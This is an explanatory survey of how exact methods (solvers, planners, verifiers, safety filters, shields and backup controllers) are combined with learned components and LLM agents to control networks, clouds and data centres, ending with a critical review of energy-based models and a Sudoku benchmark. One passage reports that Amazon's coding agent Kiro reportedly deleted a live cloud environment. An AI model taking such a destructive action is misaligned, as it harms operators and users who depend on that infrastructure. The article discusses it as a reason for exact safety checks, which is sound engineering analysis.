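# Hard constraints and exact reasoning in the autonomous control of networks and computing infrastructure

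## What is being controlled, and what "non-probabilistic" means

Software handles most of the routine operation of telecom networks, clouds and data centres. It chooses routes for traffic, machines for programs and settings for cooling plant, far more often than human operators could. A *controller* is any software that chooses actions for this infrastructure, such as a program that reroutes traffic around a cut cable. For decades, most controllers followed rules that engineers wrote. Many now contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that predicts how much energy a cooling plant will use under different settings. The newest are *LLM agents*, large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent might read the logs of a failing service and then issue the command that restores the previous version.

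A learned component that is almost always right can still make a single error that cuts off many users. Engineers therefore pair it with something exact, such as a solver, a proof or a plain rule, and often call the result "deterministic" or "non-probabilistic". These terms cover at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others. How useful each property is depends partly on the infrastructure and on how long the controller has to decide.

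### Networks, clouds and data centres

The tightest deadlines are in mobile networks. O-RAN, an architecture that opens the radio part of these networks to outside control software, groups decisions by how quickly they must be made. In the scheme in *dApps* (2025), radio scheduling (which phone transmits when) and the aiming of antenna beams must happen in under 10 milliseconds. Handing a phone from one cell to another and balancing load between cells happen in a slower loop of 10 milliseconds to a second, and general policies change on timescales above a second. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that only part of this time is available for the decision itself, because collecting the state of the network, sending messages, waiting in a queue and observing the result use up the rest.

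Wide-area networks, which join cities and data centres, are controlled at a slower pace. As *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes, a central controller typically works in cycles of about five minutes. In each cycle, it collects traffic demands from the switches, predicts the next demands, computes how to split each one over a few paths chosen in advance, and installs the forwarding rules for that split. If demand departs from the prediction, links can overload and drop packets until the next cycle.

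In a cloud, the infrastructure is a pool of servers called a cluster. The controller places programs on machines, starts extra copies when load rises, shifts users to a new release and undoes the release if it causes problems. Some of these actions take a fraction of a second, while a planned configuration change can wait hours for tests and approval. Much of the work on LLM agents concerns this setting. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes a rollback. The paper found fairly strong evidence that agents help with reading and diagnosis, but much weaker evidence for agents that change the system.

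A data centre's cooling and power depend on physics as well as software. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google controller that took a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose new cooling settings. Electrical power has to be controlled faster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 AI chips, where a controller measures each power device every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and lowers the chips' power limits when the draw nears 97% of what the device can supply. The controller has to act before a circuit breaker trips, which takes about 45 seconds when a main switchboard carries 1.2 times its rated load.

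### The control loop

Controllers in all these places repeat a cycle of observing the infrastructure, deciding what to do and acting on it. *Controllers*, a page in the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running clusters, explains the idea with a thermostat. The dial setting is the desired state, the room temperature is the current state, and the thermostat switches equipment on or off to bring the room closer to the setting. Telecom engineers often divide the cycle more finely into monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, all using a shared store of knowledge. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) traces this template to early research on self-managing computers.

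A script that upgrades fifty routers in a fixed order, whatever happens to the first, is what *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls open-loop automation. A closed loop watches the outcome and can correct itself. The paper also lists options for the "decide" step: fixed rules, optimisation over an explicit model, a learned policy that maps observations to actions, or a planner that weighs several steps ahead. One controller can combine them.

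Meanwhile the infrastructure keeps changing. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing a large cloud network's capacity among its users. An exact method took about 350 seconds, during which the traffic drifted by roughly 20%, so its answer was optimal for traffic that had since changed. A common shortcut took about two seconds and reached 92% of the optimum.

### Constraints, models and the programs that use them

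A *hard constraint* is a condition that every permitted action must satisfy, whatever the benefit of breaking it. Violating a *soft constraint* only lowers an action's score. Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* documents both. If an operator writes that a program is "required" to run on a machine with a solid-state disk, the scheduler will not place it anywhere else, even if the program must wait. If the operator writes "preferred", with a weight between 1 and 100, the scheduler adds that weight to the score of each machine that has the disk and picks the machine with the highest total, so the program may still run on a machine without the disk.

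An *invariant* is a stronger requirement because it must hold in every state the system reaches, as in "at least two copies of the customer database are running at all times". A hard constraint on actions does not by itself guarantee an invariant. For example, Kubernetes applies its "required" rule when it places a program on a machine, but if someone later changes the machine's label so that it no longer qualifies, the program stays there.

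A computer needs two written inputs to check anything exactly. The *specification* states formally what the system must or must not do, for instance that no traffic from the guest network reaches the billing servers. The *system model* describes the infrastructure mathematically, for instance as a graph of the routers with their links and forwarding rules. Neither can replace the other. Belter and Głąbowski illustrate this with digital twins, which are live software replicas of a network. A twin can predict what an action will probably do, but that prediction does not settle whether the action should go ahead.

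Three kinds of program put these inputs to work:

- *Formal verification* is proof by computer that a design, configuration or program meets its specification in every case the system model covers. A verifier might prove that no packet, whatever its address, can pass from the guest network to billing.
- A *solver* finds values that satisfy all the stated constraints or, if it is complete and has enough time, proves that none exist. It might fit forty programs onto ten servers without exceeding any server's memory, or prove that they cannot fit.
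- A *planner* searches for a sequence of actions from a given state to a goal, using the stated preconditions and effects of each action. Asked for a router upgrade, it would first move the traffic elsewhere, because the upgrade has the precondition that the router is idle.

### Four meanings of "non-probabilistic"

The weakest meaning of "non-probabilistic" is repeatability: the same input always gives the same output. A language model normally picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random, in proportion to probabilities it has computed. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always take the most likely token (greedy decoding). This should make the model repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one question at temperature zero. The cause was the server's workload. Servers process requests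 in batches, the size of a batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently in a different order. The rounding differences rarely matter, but in this test all the answers agreed for 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with one token and eight with another. With routines that keep the order fixed for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, so a language model can be repeatable if its operator accepts slower processing. In a separate test, a batch of work that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with these routines.

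Exact inference is a stricter requirement, because the procedure must return the true answer to the problem as stated, such as the shortest route or a proof that no route exists. Greedy decoding can miss even the answer that the model rates most probable, since, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes, each choice is only locally best. Suppose an answer has two words. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 as the first word and B a probability of 0.4. The best continuation after A has probability 0.5, and the best after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with an answer of probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the best answer that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Developers of energy-based models, which score a whole candidate answer at once, claim that their models avoid this weakness.

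Even a perfect search returns only the output that the model scores highest. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran an exact search on a neural translation model and found that the highest-scoring output was an empty translation for more than half of the test sentences. The usual approximate search had produced usable text partly because it missed that optimum. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem on a train puzzle, where the models assigned higher scores to their own greedy answers than to the optimal solution. The evidence here is one puzzle and an old translation model, but the reasoning is general. Finding the exact optimum of a learned score does not guarantee a correct result for the network or the cloud.

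In a third sense, "non-probabilistic" means that the constraints are hard. An instruction in a language model's prompt, such as "never delete a production database", works like a soft constraint with a very large weight. It makes the forbidden command less likely but still possible, even with random sampling switched off, because that command may be the most likely continuation on some inputs. Developers can add a grammar that blocks malformed output, which is a hard constraint, but mostly on form. Li and colleagues observe that an answer can fit the required format and still exceed a quota that several services share.

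In its strongest sense, "non-probabilistic" means that a guarantee holds for every case in the system model, whereas a test only measures a success rate. Greedy decoding can make a language model's output repeatable, which helps an engineer reproduce a failure, but 10,000 passed tests still don't prove that the model will handle the next input correctly. Even one extra line in a log file makes a new input. A proof covers only the system model, and software with no learned part can fail outside it, as the automation behind Amazon's DynamoDB database did in the outage of October 2025.

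### Why a success rate worries operators

If each action succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* actions is error-free with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one error. A controller that acts every five minutes performs 1,000 actions in three and a half days, and one that acts every 100 milliseconds performs them in 100 seconds. To make 99% of 1,000-action runs error-free, the error rate per action would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

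Real errors are seldom independent, so the figure of 0.37 is an illustration rather than a forecast. Actions share a model, the same stale measurements and often the same misleading log entry. In the extreme case, every action fails in one run out of a thousand and none fails in the other 999, but the average success rate per action is still 0.999. An operator may prefer scattered errors, because when errors are correlated, a retry or a second copy of the same model fails for the same reason as the first.

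Decisions can also miss their deadlines together when requests have to queue. In a test by Li and colleagues, every decision met its 10-second limit when requests arrived alone, but none did when about five requests arrived each second and had to queue. A queue cannot keep up unless λ*S*/*c* is below 1, where λ is the number of requests per second, *S* the average time each one occupies a decision slot and *c* the number of slots. With one slot and five requests a second, decisions must take less than 0.2 seconds on average. Papers rarely publish the figures needed for this check. Of the 139 groups of papers the survey covers, 50 claim that their software fits a control loop or time budget, and four of those support the claim with a matching measurement.

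### Where an exact part can sit

The exact part of the system can make the decision itself. A language model may turn an operator's request into a formal problem, but only a solver or planner chooses the action.

Alternatively, the learned component proposes an action and the exact part checks it. Zhang and colleagues base their reference design on this separation between writing a proposal and executing it. The check may be a formal verifier that examines a new router configuration, or a short list of forbidden commands. Such a list might have stopped Amazon's coding agent Kiro when it reportedly deleted a live cloud environment. Every check risks a *false refusal*, which means blocking a safe action. For example, a rule against all deletions would also block the deletion of an empty test database that nobody wants.

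Fast control loops have no time to wait for a better proposal, so the exact part often corrects the action. A *safety filter* passes, corrects or replaces each proposed action to keep the system in its safe states. For example, if a learned controller proposes a fan speed that would let servers overheat, the filter substitutes the nearest speed that keeps them cool. A *shield* is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a finite system model and a logical specification. For a small cluster, it could be a table of which servers the controller may switch off for each combination of running and failed servers.

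A *backup controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the main controller might let the system leave its safe states, as when Google's cooling plant returns to its on-site rules. The takeover must also work when the main controller stops sending signals. In Meta's data centre, each server itself reverts to a safe power limit if the regular signal from the power controller stops.

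The last position is before deployment, when engineers can try to certify the learned component. For example, they might prove that a trained neural network that sets sending rates never raises them when congestion increases, for any measurement within a stated range. Nothing then has to intervene while the controller runs, but the proof applies only to that trained network, so engineers have to prove the property again after retraining.

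## Planners and solvers that make the decision

When a solver or planner makes the decision, a learned component can help by translating the request, forecasting demand or suggesting where to search first. Its errors can still lead to a poor decision, but the chosen action will satisfy every constraint in the formal problem. Placing jobs on machines is a good first example, because a small version can be worked out on paper and Meta has run a very large one.

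### Placing jobs on machines

Suppose two machines have 10 cores each, and jobs that need 4, 4, 6 and 5 cores arrive in that order. The first-fit rule puts each job on the first machine with enough free cores. Both 4-core jobs go to machine 1, which then has 2 free cores. The 6-core job goes to machine 2, which then has 4. The 5-core job now fits on neither machine, although 6 cores are free in total.

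A solver considers all four jobs together. In integer programming, the engineer defines a variable *x*ᵢⱼ that equals 1 if job *i* runs on machine *j* and 0 if it does not. With *c*ᵢ for the cores that job *i* needs, there are two kinds of constraint:

- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every job *i*, so each job runs on exactly one machine.
- Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 10 for every machine *j*, so no machine exceeds its cores.

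The solver finds {6,4} and {5,4}, which use 10 and 9 cores. Three jobs are already running, so this placement requires moving a 4-core job from machine 1 to machine 2. Moves disrupt users, so the engineer adds an objective, a quantity for the solver to minimise. If *p*ᵢⱼ is 1 if job *i* is now running on machine *j* and 0 otherwise, then Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(1 − *x*ᵢⱼ) counts the moves, and its minimum here is one.

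If a 2-core job is added, the five jobs need 21 cores, but the two machine constraints together allow only 20, so the solver proves that no placement exists. The operator then knows that they must add a machine or postpone a job, and that a better placement rule would not have helped.

Most proofs require more than adding up totals. Three 6-core jobs need only 18 of the 20 cores, but they cannot fit because each machine has room for just one. An integer-programming solver typically starts by letting the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. In this relaxed version, two jobs get a machine each and the third runs half on one and half on the other. The solver then branches by forcing the split job onto machine 1 and solving again, then doing the same for machine 2. It keeps branching until it finds a whole-number answer or every branch has failed. The relaxed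 problem also gives a limit on how good any answer could be, so a solver that stops early can still bound how far its best answer is from the optimum.

A solver may have too many branches to search in the time available. Forty jobs can be assigned to ten machines in 10⁴⁰ ways, and although a good solver rules out most of these in large groups, there is no guarantee that it will finish in time.

### Solvers in data centres

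Kubernetes and most other cluster managers avoid this risk by placing one job at a time, on the permitted machine with the highest score. Large clusters often score only a sample of machines to save time, and the sample can miss the only machine that would have worked (Rong, Budiu and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling a Declarative Cluster Manager Architecture with Query Optimization Techniques*).

Declarative Cluster Management (DCM) uses a solver to decide which machine runs each job. *Building Scalable and Flexible Cluster Managers Using Declarative Programming* (Suresh, Loff and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in building a Kubernetes scheduler, a manager for virtual machines and a distributed database. DCM keeps the state of the cluster in database tables, where the column for each job's machine holds unknowns. Engineers write policies in a variant of SQL, the standard database query language.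 A CHECK clause is a hard constraint, such as "the job's machine must not be short of memory", and a MAXIMIZE clause is an objective, such as the free memory on the fullest machine. DCM combines the tables and policies into one problem, and an off-the-shelf solver assigns machines to up to 50 jobs at once.

Rong and colleagues report that DCM was up to twice as fast as the standard Kubernetes scheduler on a 500-machine cluster, measured by 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of decisions finish). When they replayed job records from Microsoft's Azure cloud on simulated clusters of up to 50,000 machines, that latency rose to about 8 seconds. Most of the delay came from writing out the problem before the search began. In the hardest workload, this step took about 7 seconds at the 95th percentile, and the solver took 0.7 seconds.

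The remedy was to leave most machines out of the problem. DCM now works out in advance which machines the hard constraints allow or exclude, adds those with the most spare capacity, and gives the solver fewer than 1,400 of the 50,000. This cut the 95th-percentile latency to between 80 and 800 milliseconds. If the solver finds no placement on these machines, one may still exist on the others, so DCM tries again with all of them. These figures come from simulation. In 2024, Kumar, Mauri Ruiz and colleagues wrote in *Optimizing Resource Allocation in Hyperscale Datacenters* that they knew of no report that a company had adopted DCM.

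Meta's Resource Allowance System (RAS) has a much longer record in service. *RAS* (Newell, Skarlatos and colleagues, 2021) describes almost two years of operation across the company's whole fleet, which then had millions of servers. About once an hour, the solver divides a region's servers among thousands of reservations, each of which guarantees a team a certain capacity. Within each reservation, a conventional rule-based scheduler places programs on servers in seconds.

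The most important constraint protects each team against the loss of a main switchboard, which supplies power to thousands of servers. Let *T* be the total capacity in a reservation, *L* the largest share of it on any one switchboard, and *C* the capacity that the team requested. RAS requires

*T* − *L* ≥ *C*.

A team that must still have 100 equal servers after losing a switchboard would need 200 if they were split evenly between two switchboards, but only 125 if they were spread evenly over five, since losing one would leave 125 − 25 = 100. The objective therefore penalizes *L*, as well as crowding servers onto one rack or switchboard and moving them between teams. The penalty for moving a server with running programs is ten times that for moving an idle one.

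The full problem is too large to solve directly. Newell and colleagues give the example of a region that would need 200 million variables even after RAS merged identical servers into a single count, but their solver could handle only about 10 million within the hour. RAS therefore first solves the problem without the rack-level goals, which makes many more servers interchangeable, and then refines the reservations whose rack placement is worst. In a region with several hundred thousand servers, the whole process took 30 minutes on average and 41 minutes at the 99th percentile.

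Under the earlier rule-based method, an average of 15.1% of a service's servers sat on its most heavily used switchboard. RAS cut this to 5.8%, and then to 4.2% after Meta added switchboards, close to the 4.06% minimum that the available hardware allowed. Spare power on the most heavily loaded switchboards rose from almost none to 11%.

However, RAS relaxes its constraints when they conflict. It does not let any violation get worse than before, and it gives fixing violations a high priority in the objective. Teams that cannot wait an hour can use an emergency route that assigns servers directly, which may break some placement guarantees until a later run restores them.

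### When solving takes too long

Meta later gave up exact solving for this task. By 2024, a large region had 700,000 servers and 6,000 reservations, and the company had cut the time limit for solving from 20 minutes to 10. Kumar and colleagues report that solving times were unpredictable and that rounding errors sometimes caused the solver to classify a solvable problem as impossible. Splitting the problem into hundreds of parts helped until new requirements made it ten times larger.

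The replacement was local search, which starts from the current assignment, tries moving servers and keeps the moves that improve the objective without violating a constraint. On four production problems, local search took 146 to 214 seconds, compared with 350 to 557 seconds for the exact solver working on separate parts of each problem. The local search results were less than 0.6% worse. The engineers wrote that their "unwavering faith" in the optimality of mixed-integer programming, the method behind RAS, had led them on "a lengthy detour".

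Local search still respects the constraints, but it cannot prove that a placement is the best possible or that no valid placement exists. Kumar and colleagues built a test in which all the jobs fit only if every machine is exactly full. With 310 jobs, the exact solver placed all of them, while local search placed about 97% but was over 200 times faster. With ten times as many jobs, the exact solver found no solution in 10 minutes, while local search again placed about 97%. Meta still uses exact solvers for smaller problems with looser deadlines, such as the weekly schedule for installing and removing server racks.

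Learning can also narrow the exact search. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-based Two-tiered Online Optimization of Region-wide Datacenter Resource Allocation*, trained a neural network to decide how much of each reservation should come from each switchboard. An integer-programming solver then chose the individual servers. The combination was about 100 times as fast as the solver alone, with results more than 15% better. Since nothing can beat a completed exact search on the same objective, the solver alone had probably run out of time. The combined method still enforces the constraints, but it no longer proves its answers, because if the network picks a bad split, the solver may find no placement even though one exists.

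### Planning a sequence of actions

A placement is a single decision, but recovering a failed service takes several steps in the right order. Planners usually read such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions, and a task file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal.

Suppose servers A and B both run a faulty release of a web shop and both receive customers' traffic. The goal is for both to run the old release and receive traffic again, and the shop must stay reachable throughout. There are three actions. *Drain* takes a server out of service, *roll back* installs the old release on a drained server, and *return* puts a rolled-back server into service. In PDDL, the first is:

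```
(:action drain
  :parameters (?s ?other - server)
  :precondition (and (not (= ?s ?other))
                     (serving ?s) (serving ?other))
  :effect (not (serving ?s)))
```

The precondition keeps the shop reachable, because it allows a server to leave only while another is serving. A planner searches the states the actions can produce and finds a six-step plan: drain A, roll it back and return it, then do the same for B. If A has a hardware fault and cannot serve, B can never be drained. The planner then proves that no plan exists, and a human has to decide whether a short outage is acceptable.

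Each server has two possible releases and is either in or out of service, which gives four conditions per server and 16 states for two servers. Fifty servers would have 4⁵⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Planners therefore estimate which states are closer to the goal and explore those first, but like solvers, they can still run out of time or memory.

### Language models as translators and planners

Few operators want to write PDDL during an outage, but a language model can translate their requests into it. In LLM+P, published by Liu, Jiang and colleagues in 2023, a person supplies the domain file and the model translates the request into a task file. A classical planner then finds the plan, and the model puts it back into plain language. The plan is correct for the translated task, which may not be the intended one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark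 where only 25% to 34% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, called LLM-Modulo. The language model generates a whole plan, and a set of exact critics test it. If the model generated a plan to drain A and then B, a critic would simulate the steps and report that the second is not allowed because no other server is in service. The model would then revise the plan for the critics to test again. Any plan that passes is correct by the critics' standards, even if the model is unreliable. However, the loop may never produce an acceptable plan, and its failure does not prove that no plan exists.

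Language models can now produce correct plans on their own. The proposal assumed that they could not, which was a fair description of earlier models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition and checked every answer with a plan validator. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

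Results varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In one domain, Gemini solved all 45 tasks, while the best classical planner overall solved 30. In a domain about coordinating rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and that planner solved 31. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large groups of AI chips.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models find the shortest possible plans. Its puzzles involve digging labelled blocks out of towers and stacking them in a given order. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some puzzles with more than 100 target blocks, whereas LAMA, a widely used classical planner, had difficulty at about 25. A simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan, so these puzzles suit a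 model that spots the pattern. As the puzzles grew, Gemini's plans went from optimal to invalid, and almost none were valid but longer than necessary. In a variant where two target blocks shared a tower, its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

Operators therefore cannot rely on a gradual decline in quality to warn them. This lack of warning justifies the critics in LLM-Modulo better than the old claim that models cannot plan. Checking a plan also takes little compute, because a validator only has to step through it once, however long the model took to find it.

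### Rules that a model writes in advance

The learned component can also finish running before the controller starts. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. Google used it to improve the rule that ranks machines for new jobs in its clusters, scoring each version in a simulator that replayed past workloads.

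The resulting rule fits in a few lines. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*),

and the highest score wins. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two favour machines where the job would use both resources in equal proportion, so that neither is left stranded. Take a job that needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3.25 and loses, although it has more room, because the job would leave it with a lot of memory for its two remaining cores.

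According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It is repeatable and runs almost instantly, and engineers can read and debug it, which was a reason for choosing it over a trained network. It has not been proven optimal, and like first-fit it places one job at a time. But it only ranks machines that have room for the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity without overloading a machine.

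### Incomplete problems and uncertain inputs

A planner can use only the actions and effects written down for it. In the web-shop example, the PDDL description assumes that the rollback will work. If the fault is in the database, the controller can carry out all six steps correctly and the shop will still be down. The controller therefore has to check the result after each step and plan again when the state differs from the predicted one. Preferences are also hard to write down. Newell and colleagues investigated complaints about missed goals and excessive server moves in RAS, and found that the cause was almost always unrealistic or conflicting goals and rarely a search that had stopped too early. If a learned objective, such as the energy function of an energy-based model, replaces the written one, the optimum depends on what the model has learned.

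The numbers in the problem may also be wrong. In the two-machine example, the solver's placement leaves one core free on one machine and none on the other. If the 5-core job actually needs 7 cores, its machine is overloaded, even though the placement was correct for the numbers given. The operator could allow only 9 cores per machine as a precaution, but the four jobs need 19 cores and would no longer fit in 18, so the operator would have to refuse a job that might have run without trouble.

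A forecast can replace a fixed margin, as in the wide-area networks that predict traffic every five minutes. The controller can also plan for a possible future and revise the plan often. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* applies this idea to server racks, which take up space, power and cooling for years. Before placing a rack, the method draws a sample of future requests and solves an integer program for the current and sampled racks together. It then places only the current rack and solves again when the next one arrives.

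## Energy-based models offered as an alternative to language models

Solvers and planners can use only the constraints that someone has written down. An energy-based model learns a substitute for those constraints from examples. It is a function *E*(*x*, *y*) that takes a problem *x* and a complete candidate answer *y* and returns a number, called the energy, which should be low if the answer fits the problem and high if it does not. A computer then searches for the *y* with the lowest energy. Some developers promote these models as more reliable than language models for running physical infrastructure, but most of their published evidence comes from Sudoku.

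### How an energy function works

In Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. The printed clues are *x* and the completed grid is *y*. Because the rules are so simple, an engineer can write part of the energy by hand. Let *p*ᵢ,d be the probability that cell *i* contains digit *d*. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) includes this term in its Sudoku energy:

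*V* = (1/243) Σ_g Σ_d (Σ_{i in g} *p*ᵢ,d − 1)²

Here *g* runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes. In a correct grid, the values for each digit add up to 1 in every group, so *V* is zero. If one cell changes from 7 to 5, its row, column and box each have two 5s and no 7. Each of these three groups adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum, so *V* rises to 6/243, or about 0.025.

Since the cells hold probabilities, the computer can improve the grid in small steps. The gradient ∇*E* measures how quickly the energy changes as each number in *y* changes, and the computer repeats the step

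*y* ← *y* − α∇*E*(*x*, *y*),

where α is the step size. In the example, the step pushes hardest on the wrong cell, because no other cell belongs to all three broken groups. Every cell can change at each step, whereas a language model writes one token after another.

A low energy does not guarantee a usable answer. In a grid with no clues, giving every digit a probability of 1/9 in every cell also makes *V* zero, although no cell has a definite digit. The paper's energy therefore has additional terms that compare the grid with the known solution, which is not available for a new puzzle. A learned energy depends on its training examples to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

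### Energy and probability

The San Francisco company Logical Intelligence sells an energy-based model called Kona. Its product page, *Kona 1.0*, carries the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability", but the mathematics does not separate the two so neatly. As Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, an energy function defines a probability for every answer:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

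where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of exp(−*E*) over all possible answers. If three candidate answers have energies of 0, 2 and 5, their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The answer with the lowest energy is simply the most probable one.

A language model also has an energy function, because the negative logarithms of its token probabilities add up to an energy for the whole text. In practice, the two kinds of model differ in how hard it is to find an answer. A language model splits the probability into one factor per token, which makes it easy to produce an answer. An energy-based model can score the answer as a whole, but Dai and Du note that finding a good answer then takes much more computation.

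"Certainty" might mean repeatability. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the Logical Intelligence executive Patrick Hillmann, describes the results of energy-based models as "deterministic and repeatable". Descent from a fixed starting point with no added noise can produce repeatable results, but so can a language model, and a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

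The slogan might also mean that the model never breaks a rule. Dai and Du represent a rule as an energy that is 0 for permitted answers and a large number *C* for forbidden ones. With *C* = 10, a forbidden answer is about 22,000 times less likely than a permitted one. However, if there are a million forbidden answers for each permitted one, a random draw from the model will be forbidden about 98% of the time. Searching for the minimum avoids this problem, but a function that jumps from 0 to *C* is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient there is zero and can't guide the search. Gradient steps need an energy that rises gradually, but then a slight violation usually raises the energy only slightly, so the learned energy is a soft constraint.

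### The case for Kona

In January 2026, Logical Intelligence announced that Kona 1.0 would enter pilot programmes by the end of March with partners in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. It also named Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, as founding chair of its technical research board. LeCun holds that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem". On this view, a system reasons by searching for the answer with the lowest energy, much as a solver minimises an objective.

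Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) argues that a language model that finds an early mistake usually has to rewrite a long stretch of its reasoning, and that its basic training in predicting the next token is a poor proxy for keeping a long plan consistent. Kona instead produces a whole plan at once, as lists of continuous numbers. Its energy also scores unfinished plans, so it can help locate the step that breaks a constraint, which gradient steps can then repair. Language models would remain as the interface to people. The essay is more cautious than the slogan, because it asks for a score that shows, "even if imperfectly", whether a plan is still consistent.

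The company's strongest later results are for Aleph, an agent that coordinates calls to Kona, language models and other tools. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) reported that Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a test of advanced mathematical proof. This score does not show how much Kona contributed. A computer also checks every proof, so a failure by Aleph leaves a theorem unproved, but the checker does not accept an invalid proof, whichever model proposed it.

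The May announcement still called the Kona platform "forthcoming". In the September interview, Hillmann gave the search for new molecules as an example of a typical use. TWiT's summary gives no results from the pilots. The Sudoku demonstration is still the main public measurement of Kona.

### The Sudoku demonstration

Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes a public website where Kona and several language models tried the same hard Sudoku puzzles. After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2% of them, in 313 milliseconds on average. The language models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, together solved 2% and took up to 90 seconds per attempt. GPT-5.2 did best among them, solving 6.9%. Kona used about $4 of computing to solve nearly 13,000 puzzles, while the language models cost about $11,000.

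The company did not let the language models run code, because they could have written a backtracking solver, which fills in one cell at a time and undoes its last choice whenever it gets stuck. A well-written solver usually finishes a 9×9 grid in milliseconds. The ban makes sense in a test of unaided reasoning, but an operator wants the right answer, and having a language model hand the puzzle to a solver is a good way to get it. If code were allowed, the solver would be the baseline for judging both Kona and the language models.

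Logical Intelligence also did not fine-tune the language models on Sudoku, whereas Kona had learned the puzzle's constraints. The company replies that Kona did not train on solved puzzles, and that fine-tuning would have tested memory rather than reasoning. Even so, the test compared a model prepared for one puzzle with models prepared for general use, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from the energy function.

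It is doubtful that the language models' failure is "an inherent structural limitation" that more computing cannot fix, as Logical Intelligence claims. A language model can't erase a token, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected one. Newer models have already disproved similar arguments that language models could not plan. The 2% figure describes models from early 2026 that their developers have since replaced, so it does not show what current models can do.

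### Energy-Based Reasoners

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more informative test. Its model is separate from Kona and has only 1.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It represents each cell of the puzzle by a list of numbers that are initially random. A small neural network passes information between the cells and computes their total energy. At each step, the program adds a little noise to the numbers and moves them down the energy gradient. It stops when the gradient is nearly zero and reads off the digits. It can also start several times from different random numbers and keep the answer with the lowest energy.

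The researchers trained the model on 1,000 puzzles with known solutions, each altered in 1,000 ways that kept it valid. Training took about three hours on one chip. The model solved 99.4% of 422,786 test puzzles with a single run, leaving about 2,500 unsolved, and 99.9% with the best of five runs, leaving about 400.

To test how much the energy mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with an update that the network learned directly. Single-run accuracy fell from about 99% to 60%, which is good evidence that the energy helps in their design. But other small models listed in the paper revise the whole grid repeatedly without such an energy, and the best solved 97.9% with one run. Training on Sudoku and revising the whole grid may therefore explain more of Kona's lead over language models than the energy does.

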